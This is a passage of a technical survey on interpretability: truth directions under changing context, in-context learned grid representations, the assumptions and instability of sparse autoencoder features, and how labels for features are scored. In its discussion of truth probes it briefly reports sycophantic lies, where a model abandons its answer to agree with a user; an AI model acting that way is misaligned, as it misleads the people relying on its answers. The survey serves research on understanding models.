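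It isn't clear why a persona prompt left Llama's truth probe largely unmoved while the chakras conversation reversed Gemma's. The models differ, and Sturgeon and colleagues mainly placed statements in the user's message, though they report similar results for statements in the model's message. Also, a Darwin prompt need not mention the aether, whereas in the chakras script the model itself makes many claims about chakras. The Gemma direction may partly track agreement with what the speaker has already said. Asking about chakras after a persona prompt that never mentions them would help test this.

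The two studies may also have found different directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model contains many truth directions, some general and some specific to one kind of statement. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction, worked well on the other four, but they did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its answer to agree with a user.

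They failed in the same way on a variant of opposite day. The prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because telling the truth broke the user's request. A single probe trained on all the datasets performed well on every one. It must therefore favor true statements in ordinary contexts and false ones when the user has asked for dishonesty.

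Lampinen and colleagues trained for the opposite result and obtained a direction that favors true statements even when the user asks for false ones. So which of these properties a "truth" direction tracks depends on the training examples, and a set of ordinary questions can't distinguish between them. Ying and colleagues also found that steering along the most general directions made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along the specific ones improved them.

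Shorter additions to a prompt can also change how a model represents truth. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, calculated a truth vector for each statement by subtracting the activations for a false completion from those for a true one. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, then measured the angle between the two vectors. In four models, the vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and most alike around the middle layers or somewhat later, but never identical. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it.

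Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, likewise found that a simple instruction to judge correctness changes the geometry of truth probes and how well they carry over to new material. These results give some support to a mild form of the changed-meaning reading. If context changes the best direction for truth, a fixed direction will pick up less of the truth and more of something else.

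Some sensitivity to context is reasonable, since a sensible reader would rate a conclusion as more likely after reading evidence for it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that truth probes respond to supporting and contradicting sentences. Moving a premise's representation along a probe's direction also changed the conclusion's position along it, so the model seems to use such directions when it draws inferences from the text. But the probes often responded to sentences that should have made no difference.

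### New structure from the text alone

Models learn the concept of truth in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, asked whether a model can also learn a new arrangement of familiar words from the text it is given. They placed 16 unrelated words, including "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid and made a list of words by moving at random between neighboring squares. Llama 3.1 8B received only this list and had to predict the next word.

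After enough steps, the model put most of its probability on valid neighbors. The researchers also averaged each word's recent activations and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. In layer 26, the plot looked like the grid. To measure this without a plot, they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the two words are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbors have similar vectors. It fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the predictions improved sharply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganizes its representations to fit the new structure, and that this enables it to do the task.

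When the text arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual order from Monday to Sunday remained in the two strongest directions of the model's representations, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

A 2026 reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduces the grid but gives a simpler explanation. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token into the current one. Others match the current word to its earlier occurrences and predict the word that followed. Each word in the walk is a grid neighbor of the one before it, so repeating a word that followed earlier always gives a valid answer. Removing the 32 heads that most clearly make these predictions reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and removing the 32 that most clearly copy from the previous token reduced it to about 0.30. Removing 32 other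 heads left it near 0.85.

The grid disappeared only when the previous-token heads were missing. In a walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbors, so the average vector for "apple" picks up a little of each. The reply imitates this with random vectors $e_i$ and a single step of mixing:

$$\tilde{e}_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbors of word $i$. The random vectors have no clear structure, but mixing them produces a clear grid. On this account, "apple" has no new meaning, and its vector merely contains information about the words before it, much as the vector for "he" contains information about a man mentioned earlier. The account is incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text but the grid appears only after many tokens.

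In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) also replicated the structure in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. They then tested whether the models could use it for anything else. After the walk, they gave examples of a rule such as "move two squares down" and asked for the result from a new starting word. Even in the best conditions, the models were right only about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so applying the rule was not the main obstacle. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports more success on an adapted version of this task.

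A direction that separates the grid's left side from its right could easily be labeled "position on the grid". In many of these tests, that label would describe what a reader can recover from the activations, not what the model uses. The factuality direction has the same problem, since Lampinen and colleagues read it after the answer had appeared and could not easily test its effect.

### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

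Lampinen and colleagues suggest that their results also threaten sparse autoencoders, because people usually assume that a feature means the same thing throughout a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace a related assumption to the training objective. An autoencoder minimizes a sum with a separate term for each token:

$$\sum_t\left[\lVert x_t-Dz_t\rVert^2+\lambda R(z_t)\right]$$

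Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $D$ holds the feature directions, $z_t$ holds the feature values, and $R$ is the penalty that keeps those values sparse. Minimizing a sum of penalties is equivalent to assuming that feature values have a probability proportional to

$$\prod_t e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

The objective multiplies separate factors together, so it treats the features at one token as independent of those at the previous token. The factors also all have the same form, so the expected number of active features is the same at token 10 as at token 1,000.

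Lubana and colleagues found instead that the number of dimensions needed to describe real activations grew steadily with position in the text. Combining the activations of the 500 tokens before a given token reproduced up to 80% of the variance in that token's activation. Any 500 vectors would reproduce some of the variance, because they span a good part of the space, but the activations were clearly more structured than an artificial signal whose statistics stayed constant.

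Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

$$x_t = Dz_{p,t}+Dz_{n,t}$$

An attention step calculates the predictable part, $z_{p,t}$, from earlier tokens. The novel part, $z_{n,t}$, is an ordinary sparse code for what remains. This method reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 2B about as well as standard autoencoders did.

The main experiment used 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike if both tokens belonged to the same event, while standard autoencoders gave low similarities in either case. On other stories, the standard codes mostly grouped tokens by word, so every "and" looked similar regardless of where it occurred. In chat transcripts, only the predictable part cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. In the grid task, the predictable part showed the arrangement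 of words most clearly. For four of nine words, replacing it with the code for another word shifted the model's predictions as the arrangement implied.

These results show that standard autoencoders miss slow-moving information, but not that their features change meaning. A feature that always meant "this is a story about sharks" would still violate the independence assumption, because it would be active for long stretches of text and inactive for others. A feature can also be active on every token of a passage under this assumption, but training penalizes each activation as if it couldn't be predicted from earlier ones.

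A related argument in the same study is that if activations vary in more ways than the autoencoder has active features, it has to cover neighboring regions with different sets of features. Two nearly identical activations can then activate different features. This should happen more often late in a text, because dimensionality grows with position. The consequences for labels are more direct here, since a feature could be inactive late in a text although its concept is still present.

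Lubana and colleagues present their method as an example, not a finished tool. It still assumes that the novel part is independent from token to token. In a Llama layer about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that deep layers may discard context the next prediction doesn't need, in which case the assumptions behind standard autoencoders could suit those layers better than earlier ones.

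## Theoretical arguments about whether a unit can have one fixed meaning

When a unit's label fails in some context, experiments can rarely show whether a better label would have worked in every context. Theoretical arguments instead address what kind of meaning a unit could have. Some come from the philosophy of language, and others are theorems about what sparse autoencoders can find.

### Context as a choice of features

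Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the feature composition view, on which a word's vector is a sum of features that each have their own meaning. "King" might combine "masculine", "royal", "leader" and "head of family". In a sentence about a toy lion, the context would remove "ferocious" and "large" from the vector for "lion" and add "cuddly" and "soft". "Cuddly" would mean the same here as in a sentence about a kitten, so context would change which features are active but not what they mean.

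Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, develop this idea into a mathematical theory, which is probably its strongest form. They assume that a model's vector for a text $x$ is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is how active the feature is. At most $K$ of the $M$ features are active on any text. No combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to canceling out, which makes it possible to work out from the sum which features are active. The texts must also be varied enough to include every combination of $K$ features in many different proportions.

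Under these assumptions, any dictionary of the same size and sparsity that reproduces every vector exactly must contain the same features, perhaps in a different order. No dictionary can reproduce every vector with fewer than $K$ active features per text, and a smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ on some texts. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could save effort with the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would also need "nosidewalk", so they would do just as well with "tree" and "sidewalk".

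In practice, dictionaries are too small to hold every feature. A second theorem implies that a small dictionary should still recover the most common features, if the sparsity setting is right and no two features always occur together. Larger dictionaries should keep those features and add rarer ones.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of five larger dictionaries, with up to 131,072 features. Random directions in such large spaces are almost never that similar. When the dictionaries came from different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. With principal component analysis, which finds directions without requiring sparsity, the median match rate was 1%.

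One feature in a 4,096-entry dictionary seemed to change meaning with the subject, because it was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. The largest dictionary had separate features for the franchise and the electrical devices. The smaller dictionary's feature was therefore a badly chosen unit, and the apparent change of meaning disappeared with better units.

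However, the theory doesn't guarantee that every feature has one meaning, because each $z_i$ can be any function of the text that meets the mathematical conditions. A feature that was active on dogs in news reports and on bad weather in novels could be one of the unique features, even though no short label would fit it. The theory also describes only how a vector is built, not what later layers do with it, so it allows for pointer-like features whose effects vary from prompt to prompt.

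### The holist view and the case of "growing"

Holism is the view that an expression gets its meaning from its relations to other expressions. Grindrod argues that language models fit this view. Words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together, while the individual coordinates usually mean nothing on their own. Two models with entirely different coordinates can represent a word's meaning in the same way if the word has the same nearest neighbors in both.

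Sparse autoencoders challenge this picture because they rebuild each activation by adding together features that seem to have meanings of their own. Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild an activation from features doesn't show that the features are parts of the word's meaning. Suppose someone prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Some columns could be reused to rebuild many different words, even though no column has a meaning of its own.

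Unlike the strips of paper, many features are interpretable, and Grindrod accepts that this favors the composition view. The next step is to look at what the features are. The main example is the word "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby Dick*, where the narrator describes "growing grim about the mouth". In a dictionary of 4,096 features for a one-layer model, only four features were noticeably active on the word:

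| Feature's label | Activation, as a share of the feature's maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" or "grown" | 45% |
| Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| Physical verbs related to the human body | 8% |

Grindrod chose this example because so few features were active, which should make it easy to see how the meaning breaks down into parts. Together, the four features indicate that the word is a form of "grow", that the narrator is talking about himself, and that the verb concerns a part of the body. But the "grow" feature alone supplies most of the meaning, and nothing breaks it down further.

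This resembles an objection that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised against breaking meanings into parts. If "red" means "colored" plus something else, that something else must already pick out red on its own, so "colored" adds nothing. Grindrod adds that features come in degrees, and asks what half of "royal" could mean. One possible answer is Beckmann and Queloz's point that a reading can reflect how strong the evidence is. Half the usual activation might mean that the text gives weaker evidence of royalty.

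A random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B also contained few plausible building blocks. Their labels included "references to air conditioning systems" and technical terms for video compression. Sparsity encourages such specific features. A dictionary with "red", "blue", "green", "circle" and "square" needs two active features for a blue square, but a larger one can have a feature for each combination of color and shape, so it needs only one.

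Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on the same level as words, and belong in the same network of similarities, rather than being the basic parts of word meanings. This conclusion requires the features to be countable, because there is always another direction between any two directions, and a network can't include them all. To support countability, Grindrod relies on the intuition that nothing meaningful lies halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems".

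The example is good evidence against the idea that features are the ingredients of word meanings, at least in this small model. But it doesn't show that a feature's meaning shifts. "Grow" could be impossible to break down and still mean the same thing everywhere. According to its automatic label, the feature is most active when something literally gets bigger, whereas "growing grim" means becoming grim. A label such as "forms of the word 'grow'" would cover both uses.

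Holism doesn't imply that a unit's meaning shifts from sentence to sentence either. Under holism, a unit's meaning depends on relations that hold across the whole model, and these stay the same once training ends. A "grow" feature might therefore mean something different in another model without changing its meaning from one chapter of *Moby Dick* to the next.

### When an autoencoder can't recover the true features

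Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that true features exist and ask whether an autoencoder would find them. In their model, the true features are independent, and each is inactive with probability $S$. The activation is a linear mixture of more features than it has coordinates. The autoencoder has no constant terms, uses the same weights to encode and decode, and minimizes only the reconstruction error.

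For their general solution, they also assume that features sharing coordinates point away from each other, like the two ends of a line or the corners of a regular polygon. If $x$ holds the true values and $W_p$ is the matrix that mixes them, an optimal autoencoder then gives

$$x_m=\max\left(0,\;W_p^{\top}W_p\,x\right)$$

Suppose that three features have values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and that the second and third point in opposite directions. The autoencoder gives them values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the first looks strongest and the third looks inactive. Without the second feature, the third would have had its correct value of 0.8. So the reading for a feature can depend on what else is in the text, even when the feature itself has a fixed meaning.

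Cui and colleagues prove that the autoencoder recovers every feature as $S$ approaches 1, when a text almost never has more than one active feature. This condition is demanding because with 1,000 features that are each inactive 99% of the time, about ten would still be active at once.

This result can't show that meanings shift, because it assumes they are fixed. Sometimes the model itself, rather than the autoencoder, loses the information. In the example, true values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activation as 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the model's later layers couldn't distinguish the two cases from this activation.

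In another of their examples, three directions are 120 degrees apart and the true values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The autoencoder gives 0.3, 0 and 0, although 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have reproduced the activation exactly. Here the autoencoder does lose information that the activation contains.

Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion largely because they rule out such arrangements. Their theory doesn't allow directions to cancel each other, as opposite directions do. The disagreement is therefore partly about how crowded the directions in real models are. Cui and colleagues simulated 200 features in 20 coordinates, while the embedding models have 3,072 and 4,096 coordinates but probably also far more features.

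### The cost of one meaning per feature

An autoencoder may also mix concepts because mixing them improves its training score. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, compare three quantities. The rate is the average number of active features, the distortion is the average squared error of the reconstruction, and polysemanticity is

$$P=1-\frac{b_1+b_2+\dots+b_m}{m},\qquad b_i=\max_{\ell}\,c_{i\ell}^2$$

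where $m$ is the number of dictionary entries and $c_{i\ell}$ is the cosine similarity between entry $i$ and true concept $\ell$. If every entry matches one concept, $P$ is 0. If every entry lies halfway between two concepts at right angles, $P$ is 0.5.

Their most general result is that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best possible combination of the other two quantities. This needs no assumptions about the concepts, since a stricter limit only removes options. But the result does not show that a stricter limit makes the best combination worse.

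To calculate the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts are at right angles and are either present or absent, that the autoencoder has no constant terms, and that each entry is a sum of whole concepts. If every entry stands for one concept, the rate $R$ and distortion $D$ then satisfy

$$D+R=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert_0$$

where the right-hand side is the average number of concepts in a text. Each concept either uses one active feature when it occurs or adds one unit of error. An entry that merges two concepts can escape this limit.

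Suppose a dictionary has room for two entries, and both can be active at once. Thunder and lightning occur together in 30% of texts, each occurs alone in 5%, and snow occurs alone in 40%. With one concept per entry, the best choice is lightning and snow. This misses thunder in 35% of texts, for an average error of 0.35. Using one entry for thunder and lightning together and the other for snow reduces the error to 0.10, because it is wrong only in texts where thunder or lightning occurs alone.

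Whether merging two concepts helps depends on how often they occur together, not on whether they are related. Two unrelated concepts that each occur in 90% of texts occur together in 81%, so merging them can also help.

This argument shows only that an autoencoder's training objective can favor units that are bad for labeling. The concepts and the merged entry all keep the same meanings throughout. But the result helps explain why a label might fail on new text. In this example, the merged entry is active in 86% of the texts that mention lightning, so an explainer could easily label it "lightning". That label would fail on a photography guide that discusses lightning but never mentions thunder.

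The assumptions are unrealistic, and Mencattini and colleagues present their results as principles rather than exact descriptions of real autoencoders. They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires different training data, but this follows only within their simplified model.

### Equally good dictionaries

Even a perfect reconstruction may not determine the features. Suppose that a dictionary has a feature for animals and another for dogs, and that the dog feature is active only when the animal feature is. If their directions are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and their values are $z_1$ and $z_2$, then for any positive $\lambda$,

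$$z_1a_1+z_2a_2=(z_1+\lambda z_2)\,a_1+z_2\,(a_2-\lambda a_1)$$

The right-hand side describes the same activation with a stronger animal feature and a different dog direction. Both sides have the same number of active features, so neither reconstruction nor sparsity favors either. Peng and colleagues point out that each feature is active on the same texts in both dictionaries. A label for what activates the dog feature would therefore fit either one. But removing the feature subtracts a different vector in each, so a label for its effects might fit only one. This problem comes from the choice of unit rather than from context, because each direction stays the same in every text.

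In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. ReLU autoencoders learned more consistent features than TopK autoencoders. They conclude that the set of features an autoencoder learns is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

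This is strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as the correct set of units. But it doesn't show that meanings shift with context, since a feature that appears in only one run could behave the same way in every text.

The features that fail to reappear may also matter less than the 30% figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The labels of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more often, and phrases less often,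 than those of stable features.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared between runs, but the region of activation space they covered did. North and east can describe every position on a map, and so can northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues think that autoencoders often make a similarly arbitrary choice. In a simulation, features confined to a plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always reappeared. In GPT-2, however, the shared region had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this arbitrary choice explains every unstable feature.

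Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes their features more reproducible, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Both reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of features strictly matched it at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million.

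Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, training on a random sample leads to the same features as training on everything. They assume that training finds a best solution and that all best solutions contain the same features. The second assumption fails in the animal and dog example.

### Features that work in groups

A label usually describes one feature in isolation, but some features tend to be active together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for clusters of these features in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They counted how often pairs of features were active on the same token, adjusted for how common each feature was, and kept only the strongest links.

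Five features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small distinguish uses of the word "how". Some are active when it asks a question, as in "How did you guys meet?", others when it expresses degree, as in "how difficult this issue is", and others when it refers to the way something is done. In less clear cases, such as "how I train you", several are active at once, which Clarke and colleagues suggest may reflect the model's uncertainty about which meaning applies. A cluster in Gemma 2 2B similarly separates possessives involving named people, generic people and things.

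The composition view predicts this, since each feature can keep its meaning while context changes the mixture. Another cluster in Gemma 2 2B is a difficulty for Grindrod's condition that features be countable. The cluster has features for "some of" and "all of", and their relative strength changes gradually between phrases like "many of" and "almost all of". So there can be meaningful positions between two features, at least for quantities. Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous, such as the meaning of "tall".

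A cluster of eight features in layer 0 of GPT-2 small is the hardest case for reading features one at a time. Seven each respond to one day of the week. The eighth looks like a second "Tuesday" feature when examined alone, but it is also active alongside the features for other days when the day's name has no space before it. GPT-2 uses different tokens for "Monday" with and without a space before it.

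The label "Tuesday" would therefore be misleading, but "a day's name with no space before it" seems to fit the whole pattern. The researchers had to look at the other features to discover what this one does, though the description doesn't need to mention them.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that most features can be interpreted on their own, although some make sense only as part of a group. They found their examples by searching for interpretable clusters, so they can't tell how common these exceptions are. Clusters became smaller and rarer in larger dictionaries, which suggests that many exist because a small dictionary must combine and reuse broad features. Clusters that represent ambiguity might persist even in larger dictionaries, since a model processing a pun may need to keep both meanings active.

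## How to score an explanation when behavior depends on context

One GPT-2 small feature looks like a "Tuesday" feature, but it also responds to the names of other days when no space comes before them. The label "Tuesday" would probably score well in most tests, because few test passages would contain a day's name without a space before it. Every label is scored on a sample of text, so when a unit's behavior depends on context, the choice of sample can determine the score.

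### What the common scores measure

Simulation is the score that Bills and colleagues introduced along with their GPT-4 labels. A scorer (a second language model) reads the label and a passage, and predicts the unit's value on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted values $\hat a_t$ and the real values $a_t$ over the tokens of all test passages:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

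A score of 1 means that the predicted activations rise and fall exactly with the real ones, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Simulation is slow, so researchers usually run it on a small "top-and-random" sample, which mixes the passages that activate the unit most with random ones.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced two scores that need less compute than simulation. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the unit. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. Researchers often report both as balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on the others. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the two scores together have a correlation of 0.61 with simulation and use about a fifth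 as many tokens.

Comparing a label's fuzzing and detection scores can reveal that it ignores context. Suppose a feature labeled "the word 'the'" is active on "the" only in legal text. In fuzzing, the marks fall on "the" in activating passages and mostly on other words in the other passages, so the scorer is nearly always right. In detection, almost every passage contains "the", so the scorer accepts nearly all of them and its balanced accuracy is close to 50%, about the same as guessing.

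Output-based scores test a label's claims about effects. For intervention scoring, researchers alter a feature while the model continues a set of prompts, and measure how much more probable a scorer finds the label $z$ after reading the altered text:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid \text{altered text})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

A very strong intervention on a feature can make the model produce the same words whatever the prompt, which makes the feature's effect easy to describe. Researchers should therefore compare features using interventions of equal strength, measured by how much each one changes the model's next-token probabilities.

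| Score | What the scorer judges | Usual contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The unit's value on each token | The strongest passages plus random ones |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the unit | Activating passages of varied strength plus inactive ones |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens fit the label | The same, with marks added |
| Intervention | Whether the label fits what the model writes | Prompts the researchers choose |

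None of these samples is designed to include the contexts where a label is most likely to fail. The original detection pipeline also used passages of only 32 tokens, and its developers expected it to do poorly on features that depend on longer contexts.

### The first strict audit

Huang and colleagues treated a label as a claim about every input. They randomly chose 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL from those whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and tested each label in two ways:

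- To find text that fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and write a sentence around each.
- To find text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label, they searched a large corpus for activating text and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit.

Precision is the share of text fitting the label that activates the neuron, and recall is the share of activating text that fits the label. The F1 score combines them:

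$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. The neurons were inactive on about a third of the text their labels covered, and the labels didn't cover half of the text that activated the neurons. The labels were still informative, since pairing labels with neurons at random gave an F1 of zero.

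The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. All 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Simulation couldn't rank these best-scoring labels by accuracy, but it may still be informative over its full range.

Their example of the label "year 2000 and 2001", for a neuron that is active only on "2000", shows how a bad label can get a perfect simulation score. If a share $p$ of texts contain "2001", the chance that five random texts include at least one and expose the error is

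$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

Only one text in 10,000 is such a text, so a researcher would need about 30,000 random texts for a 95% chance of finding one and seeing the error. But if the test sentences are based on the label, half of them should mention "2001", and precision falls to 0.5.

Some of the errors followed a pattern, but most involved text unrelated to the label. For example, one neuron was labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, so that "a negligible impact" became "a drastic impact", the neuron responded about as strongly. A label about the size of a change might have covered both kinds of phrase. The neuron for days of the week is a clearer case of dependence on context, because it responds to a day only when the word "on" comes before it.

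Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons play a causal role. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model predicts 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their values with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model predict 2001. The researchers tried such swaps in tasks about numbers, verbs, places and other concepts, with 256 pairs of prompts for each task.

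On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4's labels linked to the concept worked no better than swapping random ones. Number neurons did somewhat better than random, but much worse than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept. Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behavior as predicted on any task tested. These results are strong evidence against using the labels to choose neurons for editing. They are weaker evidence that the labeled neurons play no part in how the model uses the concept, because a model can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, and the tests covered only a few templates.

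Vague labels may be part of the problem. It is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks, and over 30% of GPT-4's labels contain "related to". Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their evaluation, but a label that could mean several things is still hard to test.

Since then, scoring has mostly moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features and from simulation to detection and fuzzing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median balanced accuracy of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. These scores can't be compared directly with an F1 of 0.56, because guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Precision tended to be higher than recall because the explainer had seen only the strongest examples, while the test included weaker ones.

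### Why labels that ignore context can score well

A label that ignores context is usually too broad for a unit whose behavior depends on context. If a unit responds only to birds in flight, the label "birds" covers everything that activates it and much that doesn't. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 scoring formulas could detect errors of this kind.

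Two tests of scoring formulas used units from vision and language models whose correct concept was known, with the inputs containing that concept marked. One test removed the marks from a random half of those inputs, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The other doubled the number of marked inputs by adding random ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. A formula passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in each test.

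Only five formulas passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the Jaccard index of the inputs that fit the label and those that activate the unit). Balanced accuracy detected the broad labels for only 54% of real units. Correlation detected them almost every time with representative samples, but only 60% of the time with top-and-random samples. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why labels with high simulation scores did so poorly in the 2023 audit.

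Balanced accuracy can be nearly perfect even when a label is too broad. Suppose a unit is active on one passage in 10,000, and its label fits those passages and an equal number of others. The label is right about every active passage and about 99.99% of inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 99.995%. But half of the passages that fit the label don't activate the unit, so precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

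A fully representative sample must be very large when a unit is rarely active. The unit in this example is active in about one in 10,000 passages, so a thousand random passages would probably include no active ones. Researchers could instead sample active and inactive passages equally, then weight the results to match their natural frequencies. But each inactive passage would then count almost 10,000 times as much as an active one, so a single scoring mistake on an inactive passage could ruin the estimate.

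Matched controls, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but lack the supposed cause, are often a better use of the same budget. For a feature supposedly about birds in flight, these could be passages about birds on the ground. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose inactive sentences that are similar to active ones and report that this exposes overly broad labels. *Case Study*, a checklist for claims about sparse autoencoder features, suggests testing a "deception" feature on sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals. Researchers should report results on matched controls separately, because these controls are deliberately difficult and the results don't estimate how often a label is right in ordinary text.

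### When the mix of texts decides the score

An overall score also depends on how much of each kind of text the test contains. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a label correctly predicts whether a feature is active in 92.7% of news passages and 69.9% of forum posts. If 95% of the test passages are news, the overall score is

$$0.95\times 92.7\%+0.05\times 69.9\%\approx 91.6\%$$

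With equal numbers of each context, the average is 81.3%, even though neither the label nor the feature has changed. A label that was wrong about every forum post would still score 88.1% on the first mix, so a high average is very little evidence that the label is accurate in the less common context.

An average score is appropriate if its mix of contexts matches the text people will use the label on. If nobody knows that text's mix, or if errors in one context are especially harmful, the lowest score across contexts is more useful. In the example, the lowest score is 69.9% whatever the mix.

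Chance can easily distort the lowest score across contexts. Suppose a label is right 80% of the time in each of ten contexts, and a researcher tests ten passages from each. There is a 72% chance that at least one context will score 60% or lower, even though the label works equally well in all of them. The researcher needs more passages per context, or a fresh sample from the context that scored lowest.

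The test should also include at least one context that wasn't used to write the label. Holding out individual passages isn't enough, because a label written from Quora questions can predict a unit's activations on other Quora questions and still fail on novels. Labels for the BERT neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied would have held up on new passages from the same dataset but failed on other datasets.

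A difference between contexts might still be noise. To measure how reliable the scores are, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored roughly 250 features each in Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

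where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between different features' scores and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the procedure changes. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that scores reveal almost nothing lasting about individual features. The table gives the results for Pythia, followed by those for Apertus.

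| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw from one collection | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
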